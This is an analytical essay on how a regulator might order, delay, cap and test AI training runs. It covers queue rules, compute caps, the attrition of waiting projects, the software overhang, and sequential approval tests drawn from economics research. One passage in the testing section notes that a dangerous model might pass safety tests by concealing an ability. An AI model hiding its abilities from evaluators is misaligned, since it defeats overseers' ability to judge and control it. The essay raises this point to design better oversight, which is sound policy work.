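Changing the order of reviews changes who waits and what applicants do to improve their position. If all reviews take about the same time, it does not change the average wait, because moving one application forward moves others back.

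| Rule | Who goes first | What applicants spend effort on | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The earliest to file | Early and speculative applications | When each application arrived |
| First ready, first served | The first to meet set conditions | Buying chips or finishing tests early | How to verify that a project is ready |
| Batches | Everyone who files by the closing date, together | Getting something in by that date | How to rank a batch too large for the staff |
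| Priority classes | Projects in the favoured class | Making a project look as if it belongs there | Which projects deserve priority |
| Lottery | Anyone eligible, by chance | Entering several times | Who controls each applicant |
| Merit hearing | The best project, or the best-argued one | Lawyers, experts and lobbying | How the rival projects' risks and benefits compare |
| Auction | The highest bidder | Raising money and guessing rivals' bids | How many places to sell, and whether bidders are colluding |

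A first-come, first-served queue requires the least judgement and leaves officials little room for favouritism. For training runs, it would reward companies that have enough staff to prepare applications for models they may never build. A developer that delayed filing to finish its risk assessment would end up behind one that filed without doing an assessment.

Under a first-ready rule, a speculative application does not hold up a project that could start tomorrow. The definition of "ready" matters a lot, though. If it means having the chips installed, developers will compete to install them first, and 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. If it means that outside evaluators have confirmed the data centre's security and tested the shutdown procedure, developers at least compete to do something useful. Developers will still be in a hurry, so the evaluators would need tests that could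 not be passed on paperwork alone.

Reviewing applications in batches removes the advantage of filing a day before a rival. With a closing date every three months, applicants wait about six weeks longer on average before anyone starts reading, but reviewers can compare similar projects and use the same tests for several of them. They could also announce all decisions on the same day, so that no developer gains a head start because its application was reviewed first.

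Priority classes can greatly delay other applications. Suppose four of the 11 applications a year are for safety research and go ahead of the rest, though without interrupting a review in progress. The average time from filing to decision falls from 12 months to about 2.4 months for the favoured applications and rises to 17.5 months for the other seven. Developers then have a strong reason to describe ordinary projects as safety research, and officials will often struggle to prove them wrong because many experiments improve both safety and capability.

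To keep total losses lowest, the agency would divide each project's monthly loss by the length of its review and start with the highest result. The project with the highest monthly loss therefore doesn't always go first. Suppose one project loses $12 million a month and needs a four-month review, while another loses $5 million a month and needs a one-month review. Together they lose $73 million before both have decisions if the four-month review goes first, but $65 million if the one-month review does. However, the agency has to get the figures from the developers, who gain by exaggerating their losses.

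An auction would at least make companies pay for exaggerating. The government would receive that money, whereas the money companies spend on racing to file is mostly wasted. However, the amount a company would pay for permission is a poor measure of whether it should get permission. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $500 million from a model, after all other costs. If one plans to spend $100 million of that on safeguards, it can bid at most $400 million, and the careless one can outbid it. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious developers or concentrating power in a few companies. An auction open to every applicant could do both.

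Lotteries are cheap to run and give a small company the same chance as a large one. If winners can sell their permits, lotteries also attract people who don't intend to train anything. Random selection doesn't take safety into account, so it makes sense only among projects that have already met a safety standard.

Only a merit hearing directly compares how dangerous the projects are. That makes it attractive in principle, but a panel would have to judge which of two models that do not yet exist will be safer, and this is the skill regulators currently lack most. Hearings also take up scarce reviewers' time, so the queue grows while officials decide how to order it. If the agency has not said what it will consider, applicants have to argue every point they can think of. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department's new chip licences have this problem because officials will review them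 case by case, with no stated factors.

A regulator of training runs would probably do best to decide whether a project is safe enough separately from when it can go ahead. It could refuate every project that fails a published standard, put the rest into quarterly batches, and hold a lottery whenever a batch is too large. The lottery would not favour the safest project, but officials would not have to pretend they could identify it. American regulators have tried hearings, lotteries and auctions in turn for mobile phone licences.

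### The AI Futures cap on research compute

A government could also limit how much computing power each company uses to make its models more capable, instead of running a queue. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) lists approval before training runs among possible restrictions on AI development, but he is most enthusiastic about a cap on research compute. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026), published a detailed version of this idea later in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its chips, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would then limit the share that goes to capabilities research.

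Their definition of this research is broad. It covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and the internal use of AI for any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts in full. So does computing power used to serve customers if the company later trains on the results. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

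| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. With the customer work that feeds into training included, the capped total falls from 66% to 20%. The source's main estimate uses a stricter cap of 15%.

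For the developer with 100,000 chips, a 15% cap would leave 15,000 for all its capabilities work. The run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 579 days on those chips, compared with 87 days on the full fleet, and would leave none for experiments. The developer would probably choose a smaller run. It would not need anyone's permission, and its managers rather than officials would decide which project went first.

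The period over which the auditor measures the cap matters too. If the company only had to average 15% over a year, it could use its whole fleet for about 55 days and then stop. The longer web version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a disclosure every two weeks. If the cap applied to each disclosure separately, the company couldn't do such a concentrated run.

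#### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI systems. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

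Whether the delay would be this long depends first on how much progress slows when researchers have less compute. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the capped compute by a factor of 4.4, but progress would probably slow by less than that, because the company would keep its existing models and what it had already learned, and would cancel its least promising experiments first. If new ideas needed little compute to test, the cap would slow progress even less.

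The estimate also depends on how fast companies add chips, because the cap is a percentage of a company's compute, not a fixed amount. If a company doubled its total compute every year, 15% of the new total would exceed 66% of the original total after a little over two years. A legislator who wanted a lasting limit would have to lower the percentage over time or set a fixed quantity. The auditor must also be able to find all of a company's compute and tell what the company is using it for.

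In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a different way to handle that last problem. Instead of capping capabilities research, they suggested minimum shares for other uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, because a company would gain little from discoveries it had to share with its rivals.

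#### How a cap differs from a queue

When an authority delays only large runs, researchers can keep finding better methods in small experiments that need no approval. Lifland calls the resulting stock of not-yet-used improvements a software overhang. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a run delayed by two years could achieve as much as one with four times the compute at the start of the wait. Approval might then cause a sudden burst of progress. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen during the wait. A six-month delay at the same rate would be equivalent to only about 1.4 times the compute, so the objection applies mainly to long waits.

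A cap also limits small experiments, so it should reduce this accumulation. It partly avoids the bankruptcy problem too, because a company can keep training while it earns money from customers. But companies would not all earn the same. If all the large companies nearly tripled the capacity they offer to customers, as in the table, prices would probably fall. A new company with no customers would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. A company gives up less under a cap if it is generally better at selling products than at making breakthroughs. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and that cynics might point out that Meta fits this description.

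A cap's biggest weakness is that it involves no judgement about any particular model. A careless developer may use its 15% on its most dangerous project, while a careful developer with a convincing safety case gets no more than anyone else. Leicht therefore distinguishes resource limits from safety gates and from speed limits, which allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. He wants to combine all three in sequence. He likes that resource limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they seem fairly easy to game.

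Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would first define when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. The government would wait until a company crossed that threshold before encouraging it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Starting later avoids burdens that might prove unnecessary, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

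Opinions also differ on whether to limit research compute or to keep new models out of research for a while, as with the nine-month rule. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block internal use, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, elifland and romeo (2026) rated caps as similarly good or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more long-term benefits. They think the choice is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is significantly more feasible.

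#### If companies could trade their allowances

A government could turn the cap into tradable permits. It would fix the total number of chip-hours for capabilities research, give or sell each company a share, and let companies trade their shares. If an extra chip-month of research is worth $3,000 to one company and $2,000 to another, both gain from a sale at $2,500. The permits go to the companies that value them most, and no company has to wait in a queue or argue its case to a panel.

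Carbon markets work on this principle because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The danger from a chip-hour, however, depends on who uses it. The leading developer may produce abilities that no model has had before, while a company two years behind may only repeat what others have done. A trade could therefore increase the danger without increasing the total. If the developer with 15,000 permitted chips bought an allowance for another 15,000 from a weaker rival, it could finish its 579-day run in 289 days.

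## Which projects give up while they wait

Attrition occurs when a company withdraws a project that nobody has refused, either because the model would no longer earn enough or because the company has run out of money. It determines which projects are left when permission arrives. Economists have studied attrition since the 1970s, usually in queues for petrol, housing or surgery.

### Standing in line and waiting on a list

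Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman argued in 1971 that queues might be a fair way to ration subsidised goods. Their reason, quoted in Ooghe's *Markets, Queues, and Taxes* (2019), was that time is "more equally distributed than money". An hour in a queue costs a cleaner less in lost wages than it costs a surgeon. Nichols et al. accepted that queuing was inefficient, and suggested reducing the waste by offering the same good at several prices, with the shortest queue at the highest price. An agency could do this by charging a higher fee for faster reviews.

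*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) analysed how long people would stand in line for a free good. According to *Queuing Lines and Lists*, Clemson University course notes on that paper and a later one, the wait grows until the time spent by the last person to get the good is worth as much as the good would have cost in a market.

Suppose an agency gives out three free permits a quarter, to the developers that have kept 100,000 chips idle and ready for longest. At the rental price used earlier, each idle day costs $4.8 million. If the fourth-keenest developer values a permit at $60 million, it will hold out for up to 12.5 days, and the other three have to outlast it. Between them they lose $180 million, which nobody receives. Halving the daily cost would not reduce this loss, because the developers would wait 25 days instead. *Queuing Markets*, a set of lecture notes from the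 University of Wisconsin, describes the same effect in the line for a free concert, where people queue for twice as long if an awning and free wifi make each hour half as unpleasant.

The waste can even exceed the value of what people are queuing for. In *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, Deacon and Sonstelie (1989) estimated that under petrol price controls, motorists used up 116% of the gain the controls were meant to give them. Part of the waste came from buying more petrol at each visit than they otherwise would have. Developers might likewise apply for bigger runs than they need. And if the first to arrive wins, people compete by hurrying. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) studied more than 73,000 homestead claims and found that settlers raced faster for better land.

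A waiting list works differently. A patient who needs a hip operation puts her name down, goes home and carries on with her life. Gravelle and Siciliani (2007), in *Optimal Waits and Charges in Health Insurance*, separate this from standing in line, where the cost is the work or leisure that people give up. The patient on the list loses because the operation comes later and is worth less to her by then. Lindsay and Feigenbaum modelled this in *Rationing by Waiting Lists* (1984). In their model, as the Clemson notes present it, a person joins the list if:

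V₀·e^(−gt) − c ≥ 0

V₀ is what the treatment would be worth today, t is the expected wait in years, and c is the burden of joining the list, such as the doctor visits required. The rate g combines how fast the treatment loses value with how much the person discounts the future.

An approval queue for training runs would mostly work like a waiting list, which leaves applicants free to do other things, because developers can use their chips to serve customers while an application is pending. It would work more like a physical line if developers had to keep chips, a power contract or a specialised team in reserve.

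### The survival condition

For a training run, a similar condition shows whether the project is still worth starting after a wait of T years:

v·e^(−gT) ≥ c

Here v is what the model would earn if training began today, g is the project's yearly decay rate, and c is the cost of the run. The 6% monthly loss used in earlier examples corresponds to a g of about 0.74.

In Lindsay and Feigenbaum's model, a patient incurs the cost c when she joins the list, so she has no reason to leave while the treatment is still worth something to her. A developer incurs most of c when training starts, so it can join the queue at little expense, see how long the wait turns out to be and then leave. A regulator should therefore expect developers to drop out during the wait as well as at the start.

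Take two projects that each cost $50 million to run. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if training starts now (v) | 100 | 60 |
| Yearly decay rate (g) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Value after six months | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Value after a year | 36.8 | 54.3 |
| Longest wait it survives | 8.3 months | 21.9 months |

Both projects stay in the queue for six months. After a year, A is worth less than it costs and drops out, while B stays. Without the wait, A would have made $50 million in profit and B $10 million, so the queue has removed the more valuable project.

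If the agency had instead charged $20 million and decided immediately, A would have paid and B would have withdrawn. The agency would also have had $20 million to spend on reviewers. Similarly, Gravelle and Siciliani find that the best waiting time for hospital treatment is zero if the health service can set charges optimally and doesn't want to redistribute income, and if the patients who benefit most from treatment also lose most by waiting. They think this last condition normally holds, because otherwise a patient who stood to gain one year of healthy life would pay more for a shorter wait than a patient who stood to gain ten.

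But neither the fee nor the wait depends on how dangerous a project is. Project A might be a general assistant that has to beat three rivals to market, and B a tool for breaking into computer networks, ordered by a government that will still want it in two years. The descriptions could just as easily be swapped. The most dangerous projects may often be the ones in the greatest hurry, since companies at the frontier are racing each other, but a state programme with no commercial rivals has a low decay rate whatever it is building.

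Value matters if projects decay at the same rate. Lindsay and Feigenbaum assumed a single decay rate, g, for everyone, and in their model the people who value the treatment least give up first. Differences in g upset this ordering. The longest wait that a project survives is ln(v/c)/g, so it grows only with the logarithm of the project's value. A project worth $1 billion, with the same cost and decay rate as A, would last three years, about 1.6 times as long as B, though it is worth nearly 17 times as much.

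A company can also run out of cash while its project is still worth doing. If B's developer has $6 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month to keep its team together, it fails after six months, although starting the run would remain profitable for more than a year after that. A lender could cover the gap, but would want to know when permission is likely to come.

Uncertainty about the approval date makes developers leave sooner. A would still earn a profit of $10.7 million if it were approved after six months, but only $5.8 million if it were approved a month later. If the chance of approval in that month is only 10%, it is worth spending at most about $0.6 million to stay in the queue.

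Luck also affects which projects give up. Leshno (2022), in *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists*, shows that first-come, first-served lists offer some people a very short wait and others an unacceptably long one, because arrivals are random. If waits alternate between four months and 12, half of all projects like A will drop out. If everyone waited the average of eight months, they would all survive, though a project that could last only six months would have a better chance with the alternating waits. Leshno recommends serving people in random order within a priority group, which evens out the expected wait.

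Studies of waiting lists disagree about how readily people give up. Martin and Smith (1999), in *Rationing by waiting lists*, used more than 4,000 observations from the British National Health Service and found that longer waits reduced demand for surgery only slightly. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* estimates that consumers respond to waiting about as strongly as one would expect them to respond to a price. According to Leshno, the median applicant on Chicago's public housing list drops out without getting a home. None of these studies covers companies, so they give little idea of how many training runs would be abandoned. The nearest measurements for companies come from medicines and medical devices.

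### When every rival waits too

Much of what a developer loses by waiting comes from competitors who are not waiting, so a delay shared by all developers is much less likely to end a project than an equally long delay for one developer. Suppose 0.8 of A's decay rate of 1 comes from rivals releasing better models, and 0.2 from everything else, such as customers changing what they want. If all those rivals have to wait as well, g falls to 0.2. A is then worth $81.9 million after a year, and it could wait nearly three and a half years before dropping out.

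The effect is smaller if the delay covers only some rivals. If half the competitive pressure remains, g is 0.6 and A is worth $54.9 million after a year, which is barely enough. A rival that finished training just before the rule took effect can still release its model, and so can one in a country without the rule. An ordinary queue doesn't delay everyone equally either, though announcing decisions in batches would come closer to doing so.

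A government that adds up what each developer says it would lose by waiting will overstate the loss to the economy. When A waits alone, it loses $63 million in a year, but some of that goes to rivals who win the customers A would have had. The public loses the extra benefit A's model would have brought, plus whatever A wasted on keeping people and equipment ready.

### Waits that depend on risk

An authority can make some projects wait longer than others. Gravelle and Siciliani (2009), in *Third degree waiting time discrimination*, find that giving shorter waits to groups of patients who lose more from each extra week can raise total welfare. Their earlier paper, *Ramsey waits* (2008), recommends longer waits for treatments where patients lose less by waiting. For training runs, this approach would put A well ahead of B. That would save money but do nothing for safety.

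If riskier projects had to wait longer, they could become more likely to give up. Suppose reviewers consider A fairly safe and B dangerous, and make A wait three months and B two years. A is worth $77.9 million when its turn comes, while B is worth $49.1 million and drops out. The longer wait screens out B only because B had a thin margin to begin with. If B had been worth $200 million, it would have survived a wait of almost 14 years. Officials who are confident enough in their judgement to impose a wait that long should refuse the project instead.

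A better use of risk-based waits is to let developers shorten them by making their projects safer. At the start, a month's delay costs A's developer about $8 million and B's about $0.5 million, so those are the most they would pay for stronger security that brought approval forward by a month. The incentive is strongest for companies in a hurry, which probably include most of the leading commercial developers. For patient projects, the authority needs something else, such as a minimum security standard that they must meet however long they wait.

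### Does delay protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing often argue that it favours established companies, and they have a good case when it comes to delay. An established company can fund itself from sales of its existing models while it waits for permission to train a new one. A newcomer with no product pays its staff from investors' money, and its investors may lose patience before the agency reaches a decision. The established company also benefits when newcomers are delayed, because its existing models go longer without new competition. It may even gain customers, since a start-up that can't afford to wait for its own training run might pay to build on the established company's approved model instead. *Public Health Care with Waiting Time* (Hoel and Sæther, 2001) describes a similar choice, in which patients who find waiting especially burdensome leave the public queue for private care.

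The leading company, however, often has the most to lose from a delay. Its next model is valuable largely because nobody else has one like it, so the model loses value quickly while it waits. If the company is six months ahead of a competitor whose runs are still too small to need approval, a six-month delay could wipe out its lead. The gap may close even faster because the competitor can copy published methods. Newcomers may also prefer waiting to the likely alternatives. A university team with fixed salaries and borrowed computer time could tolerate a six-month wait more easily than a $20 million fee.

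That last argument is essentially the one Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman made about fairness. Ooghe recounts that Barzel showed it can fail, because the poor may end up with less of a free good when it goes to whoever waits. Whether rich or poor people fill the queue depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, compared with how strongly it falls with price. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* also concludes from its data that rationing by waiting doesn't necessarily favour the poor. Time is probably distributed even less equally among companies than among people, since everyone has 24 hours in a day but one company may have enough cash for ten years and another for ten weeks.

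A government can help small developers more directly than through a queue. In Ooghe's model, adding queues does not improve redistribution if the government can set taxes well, at least under his simplest assumptions. For AI, the equivalent would be to subsidise computer time or waive fees for small applicants, while keeping the wait as short as the review allows.

Whether incumbents gain depends mainly on which models the delay covers. A rule that leaves existing models on sale and holds up every new one, including a newcomer's first, protects the companies already in the market. If the rule applies only to runs larger than any newcomer could afford, the leaders bear nearly all of the delay. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls between these two cases. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of that size costs $139 million. A well-funded start-up could raise that much but might not be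 able to keep it through a year of waiting.

### How a delayed run changes

So far c has stayed at $50 million, but the cost of training a model with given abilities falls quickly because researchers find methods that need less computation. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after six months it is 1/√3 of the original amount, a cut of 42%.

A developer whose application has been pending for six months can therefore propose a cheaper run that produces the model it originally wanted, or keep its original budget and train a more capable one. The table applies several estimates of the yearly improvement to the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that would have cost $417 million.

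| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cut after six months | Compute for the same model | Cost of the same model | What the original budget would now be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 29% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $295 million | 1.4 times as much compute |
| 3× | 42% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $241 million | 1.7 times |
| 6× | 59% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $170 million | 2.4 times |
| 60× | 87% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $54 million | 7.7 times |

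The range is wide because nobody can measure this improvement directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about three, from research published in 2024, and adds that the computing performance a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times each year. Together, those two rates would halve the dollar cost of the same model in six months. These works draw on much of the same research, so the repeated appearance of a figure near three is weaker confirmation than it seems.

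One way to check the estimates is to find pairs of models with similar abilities and measure how much less compute the newer one used. Another is to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the second approach and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. It also warns that a careless calculation could turn a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart into a yearly improvement of 5¹² (about 244 million) times.

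Falling costs also change the survival condition. If costs fall by two-thirds each year, A's run would cost $16.7 million after a year instead of $50 million. A would still be worth $36.8 million, so it would survive. B would be worth $54.3 million and make a bigger profit than if it had never waited. That profit is doubtful, though, because if B's developer can build the model for a third of the cost, so can other companies, and they will push down the price it can charge. A decay rate of 0.1 is then plausible only if B has a captive customer. The original condition, with c fixed, is a better guide when a developer has already committed to pay for its chips or when most of the cost is salaries and data.

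The change in the project creates a problem for the agency. If a revised application loses its place in the queue, developers will stick to outdated designs to avoid starting again. If it keeps its place, a developer can switch to a larger or quite different model at the last moment, and the risk assessment that officials have spent months reading will describe a run that nobody intends to carry out. The project could also escape a fixed compute threshold. After a year of threefold improvement, the run in the table needs only 10²⁶ FLOP, and soon afterwards it would fall below a threshold set at that level. Barnett, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours restraint, points out that the threshold would have to come down as methods improve.

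### Does delay store up a jump?

Some people worry that holding back large runs makes the next advance more sudden. Lifland's software overhang of unused methods is one reason, and another is that companies can keep buying chips during the hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued through a one-year hold, and methods became three times as efficient, the first run afterwards could have 15 times as much effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) as the last one before it. Without the hold, companies would probably have released several models during that year. Customers and security staff would have had time to get used to each, and evaluators could have noticed problems while they were still small.

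The most important reply is that without the hold, the developer would have reached the same 15-fold increase by the end of the year, or sooner. On these assumptions, the delay makes progress less smooth but doesn't make the final model any more capable than it would have been on that date. The delay also gives people up to a year without the more capable models, and whether that is worth a bigger step at the end depends on how they use the time.

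Delay could make things worse if it sped up research. Suppose developers use the chips they had reserved for large runs to do more small experiments, and methods improve fourfold during the year instead of threefold. The first run after the hold would then use a third more effective compute than it would have without any delay. AI systems that do research themselves would add to this risk, since Barnett notes that they could drive rapid progress without any new large training run. He concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

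However, the stock of unused improvements may be smaller than the yearly rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from companies training larger models. It extrapolates that two changes could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger savings in larger runs. If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would also slow efficiency gains. Some of the gain would still appear when large runs resumed, but only because the runs were bigger.

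Computing power also accumulates less reliably than methods do during a hold. Computing time that goes unused in March can't be saved for September. Companies can add chips only if they can pay for them, and some of that money would have come from the models they were not allowed to train.

The stored-up jump and the software overhang within it matter mainly after a long delay. If methods improve threefold each year, two years of progress are equivalent to nine times the compute, even without new chips. A regulator would be unwise to let a developer use the whole gain at once. It could let effective compute triple at each step and require tests before the next one, so a 15-fold increase would take three steps. Since a FLOP count doesn't capture improvements in methods, the regulator would have to set each step by the model's measured abilities.

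## What a regulator can learn while a project waits

Delay costs developers money and can drive out safe projects as easily as dangerous ones. It is worth imposing only if the authority will learn something during the wait that improves its decision.

### When waiting is worth its cost

The classic argument for waiting comes from environmental economics, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but it can't bring back a valley it has flooded. If it expects to learn more about the valley's value, it should be slower to build than today's best estimates suggest. The OECD defines the benefit of waiting, called quasi-option value, as the value of what a decision-maker learns by putting off an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step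 is hard to reverse and better information is coming.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment treats companies similarly. A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it uses up when it builds. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how their approach relates to the earlier one.

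Suppose a training run has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 500. Waiting for a review delays the model, which cuts the benefit to 80 but leaves the harm at 500.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, and the review catches every bad case | 0.9 × 80 | 72 |
| Wait, and the review catches half | 0.9 × 80 − 0.05 × 500 | 47 |
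| Wait, and the review catches none | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 | 22 |

A delay in which the regulator learns nothing is therefore worse than no delay. A perfect review adds 50 by preventing the harm, but waiting reduces the benefit by 18, so the net gain is 32. To break even, the review has to catch 36% of bad cases without blocking any good ones. If it catches half of the bad cases but blocks a tenth of the good ones, waiting is worth 39.8, slightly less than going ahead at once.

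These numbers depend on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could stop the harm after a tenth of the damage, going ahead now would be worth 85, more than waiting for even a perfect review.

Waiting can also help the applicant. If the chance of harm were 20%, going ahead now would be worth −20, so an authority that had to decide today would refuse. Waiting for a review that caught half of the bad cases would be worth 14, so the project could still be approved.

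The best length for a review depends on how fast the reviewers learn. Suppose they catch half of the remaining bad cases each month, while the benefit falls by 6% a month, as in earlier examples.

| Months of review | Bad cases caught | Benefit if the model is safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 94 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 88.4 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 83.1 | 68.5 |
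| 6 | 98.4% | 69.0 | 61.3 |
| 12 | Nearly all | 47.6 | 42.8 |

In this example, the best review length is three months. A review of 14 months or more is worse than approving the project without one. A harm of 5,000 instead of 500 would justify a longer review, but only about seven months, because the authority does most of its learning early.

Time in a queue doesn't count as review. If the application sits unopened for six months before the three-month review, the expected value drops from 68.5 to 45.3. The delay removes almost all of the benefit of the review, even though the reviewers do their job just as well.

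### Approval as a series of tests

An authority that can order more tests has to decide after each one whether to approve, refuse or keep testing. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald analysed this problem for someone who both pays for the tests and makes the decision. In the solution, the tester approves once the evidence rises to an upper threshold, refuses once it falls to a lower one, and keeps testing in between.

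Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 40% of the time. If officials start out 90% confident that a model is safe, one pass raises their confidence to 95.5% and three passes raise it to 99.2%. A failure on the first test lowers it to 43%. If approving a safe model brings a benefit of 100 and approving a dangerous one does a harm of 500, approval is better than refusal whenever confidence is above 83%.

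This assumes that the tests are independent. A dangerous model that passes one test by concealing an ability may pass similar tests the same way, in which case three passes are hardly better evidence of safety than one.

The developer would do most of the testing for a training run and pay for it, and would profit from approval even if the model was dangerous. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, adapt Wald's model to this kind of situation, with drug approval as their main application. They find that a stricter standard makes the applicant give up sooner when results are poor. For example, suppose approval is worth $100 million to a developer, each test costs $10 million and the chance of passing is 30%. If the authority requires one pass, the developer expects to gain $20 million and runs the test. If it requires two independent passes, the developer expects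 to lose $4 million, so it runs neither test and officials get no evidence.

A regulator that can keep asking for more tests tends to demand too many, because it doesn't pay for them, and applicants who expect this abandon their research early. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which persuades applicants to test for longer and leaves them better off too. An agency for training runs should therefore publish its requirements before developers start testing, and resist adding to them later.

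Henry and Ottaviani also find that letting the applicant decide when to stop testing and make a single take-it-or-leave-it request can be best for society, counting the applicant's profits as a benefit, if testing is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough. In the example above, a developer in this position would run no tests, because officials are already 90% confident that the model is safe and need only 83% to approve it. One in ten approved models would be dangerous. When testing is free and delay does no harm, they find that applicant control leads to too many harmful approvals, while an authority with a fixed standard gets every decision right.

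The model also assumes that everyone sees the results. It works equally well if the applicant can prove what it found and officials know how long the applicant spent testing. If officials don't know this, a developer could run 20 tests and submit only the best three, which is another reason to station evaluators inside the company.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, drops the assumption that the standard stays fixed. When results are so bad that the applicant is about to quit, the authority should lower the standard just enough to keep the applicant testing, and should not raise it again if the results improve. This is because more testing may still show that the project is good, and the applicant bears most of the cost. The authority lets the applicant quit only when the evidence has become very poor. Projects approved after a long time are therefore more likely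 to be bad than those approved quickly, so officials should probably watch a model more closely if it passed on the fifth attempt.

The authority has less room for this kind of leniency when the possible harm is very large. It has no reason to lower its standard below the confidence level at which approval and refusal are equally good. That level is 83% for a harm of 500 and 99.8% for a harm of 50,000. With the larger harm, a standard that starts at 99.9% can fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

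McClellan also considers applicants that know more about their projects than officials do, as AI developers usually will. The best scheme may then include a fast track. An applicant that claims to be confident faces a lower standard at first, but if its results fall below a set level, it leaves the fast track and faces a higher standard. A bluffing applicant expects its results to fall below that level, so it has less to gain by lying. Similarly, a developer that claimed its model would closely resemble an approved one could get a short review of its training run, but a bad result at any checkpoint would trigger the full process.

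Testing can continue after approval. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study a combination of experiments before approval and continued learning afterwards, with the option of withdrawing the product if enough bad news arrives. A developer can withdraw a model that it offers through a website but not one whose files thousands of people have downloaded, so evidence that arrives after such a release is much less useful.

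### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a similar question for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the new technology's capabilities, and that some industries will be unable to switch back. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster, no matter how few industries have adopted the technology.

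On these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In the paper's illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and the disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. Two further assumptions are that half of the industries using the technology can't stop using it, and that the annual damage is one to five times what they produce.

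Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the potential damage grows faster too, and because delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when more of that benefit lies far in the future. But if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption.

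Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results. The 40- and 60-year figures rest on assumed values and describe adoption across the economy, so they don't justify holding a single model for decades. A more practical result is that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve on this by keeping it out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

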